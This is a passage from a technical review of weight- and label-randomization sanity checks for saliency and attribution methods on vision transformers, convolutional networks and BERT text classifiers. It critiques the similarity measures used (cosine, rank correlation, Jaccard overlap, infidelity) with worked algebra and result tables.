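Angelakis trained the network on seven MedMNIST datasets, with images such as blood cells, chest X-rays and retinal scans, using 50 images per class. The weight test replaced all the weights at once and used four images from each dataset, 28 in total. He compared six methods, one of them his own, using four measures. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two maps, each treated as one long vector, and equals 1 when they are proportional. Top-10% overlap is the share of the 20 or so highest-scoring patches that the maps have in common, about 0.10 by chance. Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the maps as probability distributions and equals 0 when they are the same.

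| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
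| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

Randomizing the weights hardly changed the built-in map and did not change RISE or gradient attention rollout at all, as measured by cosine similarity. But the built-in map and RISE kept no more of their top patches than two unrelated maps would share. Angelakis rightly trusts the patch rankings here and warns that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth, non-negative maps.

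The reason is simple algebra. Let $u$ and $v$ be two maps with positive means, let $r$ be their ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and let $c_u$ and $c_v$ be the standard deviation of each map divided by its mean. Then

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{1 + r\,c_u c_v}{\sqrt{(1 + c_u^2)(1 + c_v^2)}}$$

When the maps are nearly flat, $c_u$ and $c_v$ are close to zero and the cosine is close to 1, whatever the correlation. Two maps that vary by 10 percent around their means and are exact opposites ($r = -1$) still have a cosine of 0.98. For two unrelated maps with the same spread $c$, the cosine is $1/(1 + c^2)$, which is about 0.75 if the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 ($c^2 = 1/3$). Two unrelated maps would also have the built-in map's cosine of 0.963 if their scores varied by about 20 percent around the mean. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness, since it is close to zero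 for any two nearly uniform distributions.

RISE and gradient attention rollout probably gave such flat maps for different reasons. RISE averages class scores over random masks (128 in this study), so if no single patch matters much, the averages are all close together. Gradient attention rollout weights the attention matrices by gradients of the class score. If the gradients are small, the identity matrix for the residual connection dominates each factor in the rollout product. Angelakis averages over all the rows because the model has no classification token, and averaging the rows of an identity matrix gives every patch the same value.

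A low cosine is just as hard to interpret. Integrated Gradients had the lowest cosine and the highest divergence, but on rank correlation and top-10% overlap, only plain attention rollout kept more of the original map. Angelakis's description of Integrated Gradients as the most clearly parameter-sensitive method under all four measures therefore doesn't match his results. The measures probably disagree because Integrated Gradients gives a few patches very high scores. Such maps have a large $c$, which lowers the cosine even between unrelated maps. The method's top-10% overlap of 0.225 is more than twice the chance level, perhaps because the input multiplier favours the same patches before and after randomization, as it does on MNIST.

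Plain attention rollout best preserved the ranking of patches, even though every weight in the network had been randomized. Some agreement between the trained and random networks is unsurprising, because the image still affects a random transformer's attention: patches that look alike get similar queries and keys. An overlap of 0.259 means that about five of the top 20 patches were the same, compared with two expected by chance.

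Angelakis is cautious about the good results of gradient attention rollout in his other tests because of its cosine of 1. This caution seems too strict for the deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore patches in order of their scores. These tests use only the ranking of the patches, which did change when the weights were randomized.

The weak measures affect other conclusions in the study. Angelakis also proposes a training procedure meant to keep the built-in map stable. When he added a little noise to the images, this procedure significantly improved the map's cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence over ordinary training on the same objective. It did not significantly improve rank correlation or top-10% overlap. A flatter map would produce the same pattern, so these results alone don't establish that the important patches became more stable.

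The randomization test also provides a baseline for judging whether converting a network to 8-bit integers preserves its maps. Angelakis converted the trained networks and compared 3,600 pairs of built-in maps from before and after the conversion. Their average cosine was 0.99996, which alone is weak evidence because a network with random weights reaches 0.963. But the top-10% overlap was 0.969, compared with 0.109 after randomization, which is strong evidence that the conversion preserved the maps.

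The test is limited evidence about transformers in general because it covers only 28 images and two transformer blocks, and some of the networks had learned little. On the retinal scans, the best version of the network had an average F1 score of 0.274 across four classes, which is hardly better than guessing. The maps of a poorly trained network may be mostly noise, and noise from two networks will differ whether or not the method is faithful.

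### A map that uses the classification head

Rollout uses only the attention matrices, so it ignores the classification head. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces the Hindered Transformer (HiT), whose explanations depend directly on the head. In HiT, patches never exchange information through attention. The classification token collects information from the patches in every block and skips the feed-forward layers. Its final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each patch in each block, plus constant terms that the method divides equally among the patches.

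The head is linear, so it can score each contribution separately. If $z_i$ is the sum of patch $i$'s contributions over all blocks and $w_c$ is the head's weight vector for class $c$, the patch's score is $w_c \cdot z_i$, and the scores of all patches add up to the class score. Because the map depends on $w_c$, it differs between classes and changes when the head is randomized at the first step of the cascade, while rollout stays the same.

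Restricting the exchange of information lowers accuracy. The larger HiT model classified 75.0 percent of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 83.6 percent for DeiT3-B, a standard vision transformer with a modern training recipe. Merging neighbouring patches by average pooling between some blocks recovered part of the lost accuracy but made the maps coarser.

Jeanneret and colleagues ran the cascade on their own method, starting with the linear head and moving down. The absolute values of the rank and Pearson correlations both dropped below 0.5, then levelled off as more blocks became random. Pearson correlation fell less than rank correlation when only the head was random. The researchers take the low values as evidence that the maps reflect what the model uses.

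That reading is reasonable, but absolute correlations make the result harder to interpret. Suppose the patch vectors $z_i$ differ mainly along one direction $q$, such as one that separates the object from the background. Then patch $i$ scores roughly $a_i (w_c \cdot q)$, where $a_i$ is its position along $q$. A random head changes only $w_c \cdot q$, which rescales the map and may reverse it, so the absolute correlation would stay near 1. Since it fell below 0.5, the patches in HiT must differ in several directions that matter to the head. A dominant direction could still account for some of the remaining similarity.

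The HiT paper also applied an adapted form of rollout and Grad-CAM to the same network. It revealed the patches of a blacked-out ImageNet picture in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. HiT's own map got 0.57, Grad-CAM 0.49 and rollout 0.40. Rollout's maps showed edges and the general shape of the object, much like the outlines that misled viewers of Guided Backpropagation, though these came from a transformer's attention. The paper did not run the randomization test on rollout, so it is unclear how much of the outline depended on training.

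### Transformers next to convolutional networks

The studies above changed both the architecture and the explanation method. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied the same five standard methods, none of them their own, to both transformers and convolutional networks. The transformers were ViT-B/16 (about 86 million parameters) and ViT-L/16 (about 303 million). The researchers took versions pretrained on more than 14 million images and trained them further on greyscale photographs of cats and dogs.

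The researchers tested the vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and feature permutation. GradientSHAP averages gradients over noisy inputs and random baselines and multiplies them by the difference from the baseline. Feature permutation swaps a patch between images and measures the effect. The researchers drew new weights for ten randomly chosen layers and left the others trained. They defined degradation as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so a value near 1 means the method depends strongly on the weights. They used 32 pet photographs in each of three runs.

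| Method | ResNet-18, from scratch | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ViT-B/16, pretrained | ViT-L/16, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.788 | 0.848 | 0.890 | 0.998 | 0.832 | 0.785 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.888 | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.922 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.904 | 0.693 | 0.571 |
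| Feature permutation | 0.762 | 0.857 | 0.934 | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.880 |

All five methods depended on the weights in both kinds of network. Among the pretrained networks, the ResNet-50 had higher degradation than either transformer on every method. For Integrated Gradients, about a fifth of the correlation remained in the transformers and less than a hundredth in the ResNet-50. The transformers' degradation was similar to or slightly higher than that of the ResNets trained from scratch, but this doesn't show that transformers make explanations more sensitive, because those networks also differ in pretraining. Cedro and Chlebus present the transformers as a comparison between two pretrained models of different sizes and report the pretrained ResNet-50 separately.

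This may not be due to the transformer architecture. Ten layers are a much smaller share of ViT-L/16 than of a ResNet, because ViT-L/16 has 24 blocks with several weight matrices each. If each matrix counts as a layer, randomizing ten leaves most of the network trained. Residual connections also carry information past the random layers, as Binder and colleagues pointed out for ResNets. However, ResNet-101 showed more degradation than ResNet-18 on every method but Grad-CAM, even though ten layers are a smaller share of ResNet-101, which is evidence against the explanation based on layer share.

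Pretraining made a larger difference than architecture. It raised the ResNet-50's degradation on all five methods, by 0.13 for feature permutation and by 0.31 for Grad-CAM. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining ties explanations more closely to the learned weights. They compared one pretrained ResNet with one trained from scratch, so results from a second pretrained architecture could differ. Their result is still a reason to distrust comparisons between a pretrained transformer and a convolutional network trained on a small dataset.

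Grad-CAM had the lowest degradation in all six networks, including the pretrained ResNet-50. Its maps are coarse and smooth, so only a few regions vary independently, and two unrelated maps can have a sizeable absolute correlation by chance. These numbers would be easier to interpret with a baseline from unrelated maps of the same smoothness, like those Adebayo et al. and Huber et al. calculated for their measures.

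### When part of the network stays trained

A 2026 comparison on ImageNet networks reported the clearest failure on a vision transformer. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes backward attribution methods as games in which two players choose routes from the output back to the input. One of these games reproduces a form of LRP known as the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, it receives the relevance

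$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right) R_j$$

where $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts. The published rule also has terms for biases and numerical stability. The authors set $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. For a transformer, they treat the attention matrix as fixed and send relevance only through the values. Rollout does the reverse and leaves the values out.

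The paper tested this rule, the starting point for its own new methods, against other methods on ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. After what the paper calls full randomization, the rule's maps on ViT-B/16 kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all methods, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. On VGG-16, another LRP rule kept 0.341 and 0.457, respectively. This insensitivity to the weights therefore appeared in both the transformer and a convolutional network. The tuned versions of the new method were only slightly more sensitive on all three networks.

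The propagation rule itself may partly explain this. If a rule passes on only positive contributions, each layer multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix. The product of many such matrices approaches one whose rows are all proportional to one another, so the final map hardly depends on where the backward pass started. Subtracting the negative contributions weakens this effect but may not remove it. Rollout also multiplies non-negative matrices, so it has the same tendency.

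These fully randomized networks kept their trained normalization layers, and the transformer also kept its trained patch embeddings and its query, key and value weights. The first block's attention matrix is therefore the same before and after randomization. Later blocks receive altered vectors but still compute attention with trained weights. A rule that follows the attention pattern should keep some of its map, so the 0.454 can't be compared with Angelakis's values for a network in which every weight was randomized.

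The paper responds to the failure with a different measurement. It treats each backward pass as a probability distribution over routes through the network and calculates the Hellinger distance between the distributions of two networks, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when they have no route in common. The distance rose sharply with the first randomized layer and levelled off close to the value for two fully random networks. For individual images, it had almost no relation to the similarity of the maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value. The paper concludes that the calculation depends on the weights even where the map does not, but accepts that the maps still fail the test.

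This diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't help someone who has only the map. The distance between routes can also grow without any change in the function the network computes. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves the function the same but sends the routes through different units. Changed routes therefore don't prove that the explanation depends on anything the model learned to do.

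The same rule also did best in a robustness test, which measured how much maps change when the input changes slightly. Its maximum sensitivity was 0.166, against 1.290 for the vanilla gradient. A method whose maps change little for any reason will score well on this test, so a robustness score means more when the method has also passed a weight randomization test.

A 3D object detector is a simpler example of a partly trained network. Its convolutional ResNet backbone extracts features from the image, and a transformer decoder uses them to locate objects. With the trained ResNet and a randomly initialized decoder, some highlights on objects remained in the saliency maps. This is weak evidence that the explanation ignores the decoder, because a trained backbone already gives objects distinctive features, and even random queries and keys can respond more strongly to vectors that stand out from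 the background. The same problem arises for a text classifier with a trained encoder and an untrained head. Randomizing the backbone as well would show whether the highlights came from its trained features, since they would then vanish. Any that remained would come from the image or the attribution method.

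## A BERT sentiment classifier randomized layer by layer

In a text model, the input multiplier comes from learned embeddings, so randomization can change it too. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the same cascading randomization on an Inception image network and on BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative.

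They concluded that explanations depend more on a model's weights in text than in images. Their results support a narrower claim, because the only similarity measure they used on both models gave about the same values.

### Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared two versions of Integrated Gradients. The global version is the standard method, including the input multiplier. The local version leaves the multiplier out and keeps only the average gradient along the path:

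$$\mathrm{Global}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\mathrm{Local}_i(x)$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the names "local" and "global" attribution. It illustrates the difference with a model of a person's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the global attributions are 105,000 and 10,000, and most of the final capital comes from the first.

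Both are legitimate answers to different questions, so dropping the multiplier changes what the explanation means as well as how it behaves under randomization. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLift and one form of LRP are also global methods. Captum, an open-source attribution library, lets users switch the multiplier off, but its *Integrated Gradients* page gives the global version as the default.

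### What the cascade did to pictures and sentences

On the Inception network, the local maps looked random from about the third randomized layer, while the global maps still showed the object. The SSIM between the original and new maps was almost twice as high for the global version. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the randomization ten times per layer, using Xavier initialization, which scales the random weights to the size of each layer.

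They attribute the difference to the multiplier, since it is all that separates the two versions and it doesn't depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2018.

The multiplier isn't the only cause of insensitivity on images. In an appendix, Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the cascade on eight methods, all without a multiplier. DeepLift and the methods that use ordinary gradients responded to the random weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, because they alter the backward pass.

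For BERT, the researchers summed the scores over each token's embedding dimensions, scaled the resulting vector of token scores to length 1, and compared explanations by cosine similarity. The cascade randomized the classification layer first, then the layer just below it, and then the encoder, BERT's stack of transformer blocks, from the top down. The median cosine similarity for both versions of Integrated Gradients was close to zero once the classification layer was random, and it stayed there as the cascade continued.

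| Similarity measure | Inception, images | BERT, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | global version about twice as high as local | not used |
| Cosine | not used | median near zero for both versions |
| Signed rank correlation | near zero for both versions | median near zero for both versions, with a wider spread |

Images and text appear to differ because the image results use SSIM and the text results use cosine similarity. SSIM responds to an outline that survives randomization, whereas cosine falls to zero when the signs become random, even if every score keeps its magnitude. Signed rank correlation on images also fell to zero at the first randomization step, as it did in the 2018 experiments. By that measure, global Integrated Gradients passes on both images and text.

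The difference is still real. The outline in a saliency map can mislead people whatever the signs are, but people read an attributed sentence as a row of green and red words, and the sentence looks different when those colours change at random. The result on text is therefore reassuring for readers of signed highlights, but it doesn't establish that the multiplier has lost its influence.

### The cancellation argument, with numbers

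Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Embedding dimensions have no visible structure like the shapes in a picture, and summing over them lets positive and negative terms cancel, which makes the multiplier's effect insignificant. The first reason is clearly right, but the second needs checking because summation is common. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the dot product of gradient and embedding, which is such a sum, as one of the two usual token scores. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing large language models through their attributions, uses it by default.

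In a simplified example, a token's embedding has only four numbers and differs from the baseline by $(0.1, -0.2, 0.2, 0.4)$, a vector of length 0.5. The table gives the token's scores under one trained gradient and two random ones, where "gradient" means the gradient averaged along the path.

| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding minus baseline | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
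| Trained gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Global scores, trained | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **1.8** |
| First random gradient | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Global scores, first random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | **0.3** |
| Second random gradient | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Global scores, second random | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | **−0.6** |

The sums in the gradient rows are the local token scores, and those in bold are the global scores. Under the trained gradient, all four global scores are positive and add up to 1.8. Under the random gradients, positive and negative parts cancel, leaving 0.3 in one case and −0.6 in the other.

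Before summation, the multiplier's effect on the scores is still easy to see. The fourth dimension differs most from the baseline, and no other dimension has a larger absolute score in any of the three cases. Summation removes this pattern within the token, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue.

But the cosine compares tokens with one another, so what matters is whether the multiplier still affects the differences between tokens. Let $d_{tk}$ be the difference between token $t$ and the baseline in dimension $k$, and $g_{tk}$ the random gradient. Suppose that the gradients have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ and are uncorrelated across dimensions. The token score is $s_t = \sum_k d_{tk}\,g_{tk}$, and

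$$\mathbb{E}[s_t] = \sum_k d_{tk}\,\mathbb{E}[g_{tk}] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(s_t) = \sqrt{\sum_k d_{tk}^2\,\sigma^2} = \sigma\,\lVert d_t \rVert$$

The sign of the score is random, but its typical size is proportional to the length of the difference vector, the embedding minus the baseline. The eight random gradients in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the token's score has a spread of about 0.66. A token with a difference vector twice as long would get scores of 0.6 and −1.2 from the same two gradients.

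Adding dimensions makes the cancellation more complete but doesn't change this conclusion. BERT's standard version has 768 embedding dimensions. If the differences and the gradients are both roughly normal, the sum is only about 5 percent as large as it would be if every term had the same sign. But every token's score shrinks by about the same factor, and a shared factor doesn't affect cosine similarity or rank correlation.

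### When the sizes follow the embeddings

Whether the multiplier leaves a visible trace depends on how much the lengths $\lVert d_t\rVert$ vary from token to token. The same calculation applies to pixels, whose three colour channels many analysts also add up. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. For two random networks explaining the same input, with normally distributed scores, the correlation between the absolute scores is

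$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,c^2}{1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi} + c^2}$$

If four fifths of an image is black and the rest is uniformly bright, $c$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.58. If the lengths of the tokens vary by 20 percent around their mean, the correlation is only 0.06. On this account, the outline survives in pictures mainly because many pixels equal the baseline and others are far from it, and summation is a minor part of the explanation.

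The length of a token's embedding does carry information about the word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. With that baseline, $\lVert d_t\rVert$ is the embedding's length. *NormXLogit* (2024) cites evidence that rarer words have longer vectors. Even with random weights above the embedding layer, a word like "fantastic" could then usually get a larger score than "it", and a reader who looks only at the strength of the colours might take this for evidence about the model.

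The effect is probably weak in BERT if the attributions are for the embedding layer's output, because that layer ends with a normalization step that gives all token vectors roughly similar lengths. The choice of baseline can matter more. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on question answering, builds its baseline by replacing the words with padding tokens but keeping the markers that open and separate the passages. A marker that is the same in the input and the baseline gets a score of exactly zero from any network, as a black pixel does on MNIST. These shared zeros would raise an unsigned correlation between two explanations of the same sentence.

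The assumption of equal gradient sizes also fails for the marker token at the start of the sentence. BERT's classification layer uses only that token's final vector, and residual connections carry its embedding upwards more directly than any other token's. Its gradient is therefore likely to be larger than the others, with or without training. An unsigned measure would count this as similarity, although it comes from the architecture.

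### Why one random layer is enough

The cosine fell as soon as the classification layer was random, when the entire encoder was still trained. The calculation for random gradients doesn't cover this case, but a similar one does. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that enters the classification layer, so that the class score is $f(x) = w \cdot h(x)$ plus a constant. Integrated Gradients is linear, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions. Token $t$'s global score is then

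$$s_t = w \cdot c_t$$

where $c_t$ lists the token's contributions to each entry of $h$. If $w$ is random with mean zero, so is $s_t$, however well trained the encoder is. The size of $s_t$ is now proportional to the length of $c_t$ instead of the embedding's length, so tokens with a large influence on the trained encoder tend to keep large scores. This part of the explanation should survive, since the encoder hasn't changed, and a signed cosine can't detect it.

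With two classes, fine-tuning may also arrange BERT's final vectors mostly along one line, from negative to positive sentiment. A random $w$ would then only rescale all the token scores together or flip their signs, as a random head could in the Hindered Transformer, giving a cosine of 1 or −1. Ten random draws would rarely split evenly between the two, so a median close to zero is evidence against this extreme case. In a milder case, the cosines would spread widely around zero.

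Kokhlikyan and colleagues found a wider spread of rank correlations on text than on images, which short sentences could also produce. Their example sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", has seven tokens including the opening marker, and the cosine of two unrelated lists of seven scores has a standard deviation of about 0.38. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, so chance correlations are much smaller. Using the absolute value of each cosine before taking the median, much as Huber and colleagues did, would help separate reversed explanations from unrelated ones.

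### A local score that may be rounding error

The local version's result on text has a more serious problem. BERT's embedding layer adds a word embedding to vectors for the token's position and segment, then applies layer normalization. This step subtracts the mean of the token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, so adding the same constant to all the entries of a word embedding changes nothing in the rest of the network. The gradient in that direction must be zero:

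$$\sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{tk}} = 0$$

This holds for every token, at every point on the path from the baseline and for any weights. If the attributions are for word embeddings before the normalization, a token's local scores therefore sum to zero over its dimensions, apart from rounding error, in a trained BERT as well as in a random one.

The appendix of Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggests that this happened. The number next to each highlighted version of the example sentence appears to be the total of its token scores. For the trained model, the total is 4.3 in the global version and 0.00000024 in the local one. The multiplier can't explain this gap of seven orders of magnitude, because embedding entries are usually well below 1 and would make the global total the smaller of the two. The local total is about the size of rounding error in single-precision arithmetic, the usual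 format for neural networks.

If that is the cause, scaling the token scores to length 1 made rounding error look like an ordinary explanation. The cosine between two such explanations will be close to zero on average, but, as Binder and colleagues warned about noisy maps in general, this gives no information about the weights. Taking the length of each token's gradient instead of the sum of its entries would avoid the problem, because a vector whose entries add up to zero can still be long.

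The global totals do fit the explanation that the signs are random. After randomization they ranged from −0.84 to 0.40, and they were negative at nine of the cascade's 14 steps and positive at the other five.

### Shuffled labels

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the label randomization test on both kinds of data. On MNIST, they compared the two versions of Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, before and after training on shuffled labels. The global maps kept the shape of the digit, while the local maps had almost no structure from the input and looked random. These results agree with the weight test and with the 2018 results for Integrated Gradients.

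For text, they trained BERT on shuffled sentiment labels and compared its highlighted sentences with those of the original model. The explanations looked quite different, but the only evidence is a few sentences judged by eye, with no similarity score. The paper also doesn't report the shuffled-label model's training accuracy, so it is unclear whether BERT memorized the labels, as Adebayo and colleagues required. If it learned little, the test compared a trained classifier with something closer to an untrained one.

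The comparison also lacks a baseline. Even two BERT models fine-tuned on the same correct labels could highlight different words, just as separately trained heartbeat classifiers gave different maps.

### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Kokhlikyan and colleagues supplemented the similarity scores with two other measures, both from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Infidelity tests whether an explanation $\Phi$ predicts how the model's output changes when the input changes by $I$:

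$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Max-sensitivity is the most an explanation changes when the input is changed slightly. Lower values are better for both metrics. Both assess how well each explanation fits its own model and don't compare the trained model with the randomized one, so even perfect values after randomization wouldn't show that the explanation depends on the weights.

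For the global version, the researchers set $I$ to the full difference between input and baseline. Infidelity then reduces to the squared gap between the sum of the scores and $f(x) - f(x')$. In theory this gap is zero for Integrated Gradients on any network, trained or random, so it measures only the error in approximating the integral. For the local version they used small random changes, so the two sets of values are not comparable. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing global and local explanations separately.

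On Inception, the average infidelity of the global version rose from 2.8 for the trained network to about 12.7 million partway through the cascade. The square root of that peak is about 3,600, which is roughly how far the scores were from the total they should add up to. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the increase to the jagged functions that random weights produce, and infidelity dropped sharply when they replaced ReLU units and max-pooling with smoother alternatives. Some of the noise in the image maps may therefore come from the numerical integration, which would make the maps look more sensitive to the weights than they are.

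On BERT, the ten-sentence averages lie between about $8 \times 10^{-18}$ and $9 \times 10^{-17}$ at every stage, with no trend. These values are uninformative because their square roots are below $10^{-8}$, while single-precision numbers close to 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. They also conflict with the paper's example sentence about the fantastic movie, for which the trained model's global infidelity is 0.75. Infidelity can't be negative, so including that sentence would make the ten-sentence average at least 0.075. Either the sentence wasn't among the ten or the two calculations differ in a way the paper doesn't explain.

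For that one sentence, infidelity fell to about $10^{-14}$ when nearly all the encoder layers were random. The researchers interpret low or falling values on text as a sign that the explanations are more trustworthy. A likelier reason for the drop is that BERT with small random weights is almost linear, which makes the integral easy to compute. Max-sensitivity is no more helpful, since for the local version it stayed between 0.033 and 0.035 throughout the cascade.

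### How much of BERT was random

The text results come from one model and one dataset. The main comparison uses a single sentence with ten random draws per layer, and the appendix shows similar patterns for ten sentences. These examples show that signed token scores change when the classification layer does, which already follows from the algebra. They are too few to estimate how often the largest scores stay on the same words, and the researchers didn't measure this.

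The cascade also seems to have stopped before it reached the embeddings. The table of ten-sentence averages ends at encoder layer 1, and the example sentence ends at layer 0, the lowest block of the encoder. Neither has a row for the embedding layer. If that layer kept its trained weights, the multiplier was the same before and after randomization, as it is for an image, and any information in the lengths of the learned word vectors could still affect the explanation at the last step.

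## Text classifiers with an untrained classification head

In the BERT cascade, the explanations stopped resembling the originals as soon as the classification layer was randomized. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021), from the same year, randomized only the classification head and came close to the opposite result. It compared a trained classifier's explanations with those of a copy with a random head and with those of a second trained classifier. For the vanilla gradient, the two comparisons gave nearly the same result. On ImageNet, by contrast, Adebayo and colleagues had found that the vanilla gradient's maps changed once the top layers were randomized.

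### The models and the token scores

The study covers four datasets, from single sentences to film reviews of a few hundred words.

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Classes | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | sentiment of financial news headlines | 4,846 | 3 | 22 |
| SST-2 | sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 9,613 | 2 | 19 |
| IMDB | sentiment of whole film reviews | 50,000 | 2 | 227 |
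| Bios | profession of the person in a short biography | 397,907 | 28 | 61 |

For each dataset, Zafar and colleagues built classifiers from four pretrained encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, and a smaller "distilled" version of each. Each classifier averages the encoder's token vectors and passes the result through a head with two fully connected layers, the first with 512 ReLU units. They trained the head either alone or together with the encoder's last two layers. Test accuracy ranged from 82 to 95 percent.

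They explained 1,000 test texts per dataset with the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. Integrated Gradients used the embedding of the "unknown word" token as its baseline, and KernelSHAP removed a word by replacing it with that token.

KernelSHAP gives each token a single score, which can be positive or negative. The other three methods give each token a vector, and Zafar and colleagues used its L2 norm as the score, which is never negative. They also tried summing over the dimensions, which gives the dot product of gradient and input. The L2 norm was better at identifying words that affect the prediction in 46 of 48 cases, so they used it for everything else.

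### Two comparisons and a chance level

In the untrained model test, Zafar and colleagues compared the trained classifier with a copy that had the same encoder but a new random head. In the different initializations test, they compared it with a second classifier trained the same way on the same data, but from a different random initialization of the head. The two trained classifiers gave the same prediction for 88 to 98 percent of the test texts.

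For each text, the researchers took the top 25 percent of tokens from each explanation and computed the Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. They included only texts for which both models predicted the same class, because each explanation concerns the predicted class.

Two unrelated explanations still overlap a little. In a text of $L$ tokens, each list holds $L/4$ tokens, and two random lists share $L/16$ of them on average. The expected overlap is therefore about

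$$\frac{L/16}{L/4 + L/4 - L/16} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 14\%$$

The exact value is slightly higher for short texts, about 15 percent for 20 tokens. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and encoder.

| Method | Trained against retrained | Trained against random head | Cases in which the two are within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
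| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |
| Two random lists | 14% | 14% | |

A Jaccard overlap of 68 or 69 percent means the lists share about four in five of their tokens, compared with one in four by chance. For the vanilla gradient, whether the other model had learned the task made no visible difference to the overlap. In one example, a headline about Nokia's falling share price, the trained model and the model with the random head had the same eight top tokens, including a comma and a full stop. In another, two trained models both classified a sentence as positive but shared only two of their six top tokens.

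Integrated Gradients depended slightly on the head. Its overlap was higher with the retrained model in 13 of the 16 cases, and the three exceptions all involved RoBERTa. For the vanilla gradient, overlap was higher with the retrained model in eight cases, higher with the random head in six, and tied in two. These results are evidence against the input multiplier as the cause, because the multiplier should have made Integrated Gradients keep more of its top tokens than the vanilla gradient, but Integrated Gradients kept fewer.

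KernelSHAP clearly passed, with an average of 29 percent across 16 cases. The average falls to 25 percent without the outlier of 85 percent for RoBERTa on IMDB, where the random head apparently gave every review the same label.

### How much of the task survives a random head

The four models with random heads still separated positive from negative sentences much better than chance. SST-2 has two classes of nearly equal size, so a model that has learned nothing should be right about half the time. These models were right 21, 22, 30 and 80 percent of the time. A model that is right 21 percent of the time separates the classes as well as one that is right 79 percent of the time, but it swaps the labels.

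In a follow-up study, *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to recognize Wikipedia articles written in a promotional tone. DistilRoBERTa reached 96 percent accuracy with its trained head and 94 percent with a random one. Another random head gave 6 percent, almost exactly the result of swapping the two labels. Three others gave 28, 29 and 71 percent, roughly what a model would get by always choosing the same class.

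These numbers suggest that the encoder's output already separates the two classes along one main direction. If so, a random head only rescales the class score or flips its sign, and a faithful explanation should still point to many of the same words. Binder and colleagues' objection to the cascade applies more strongly here than in image networks, because almost the entire network stays trained.

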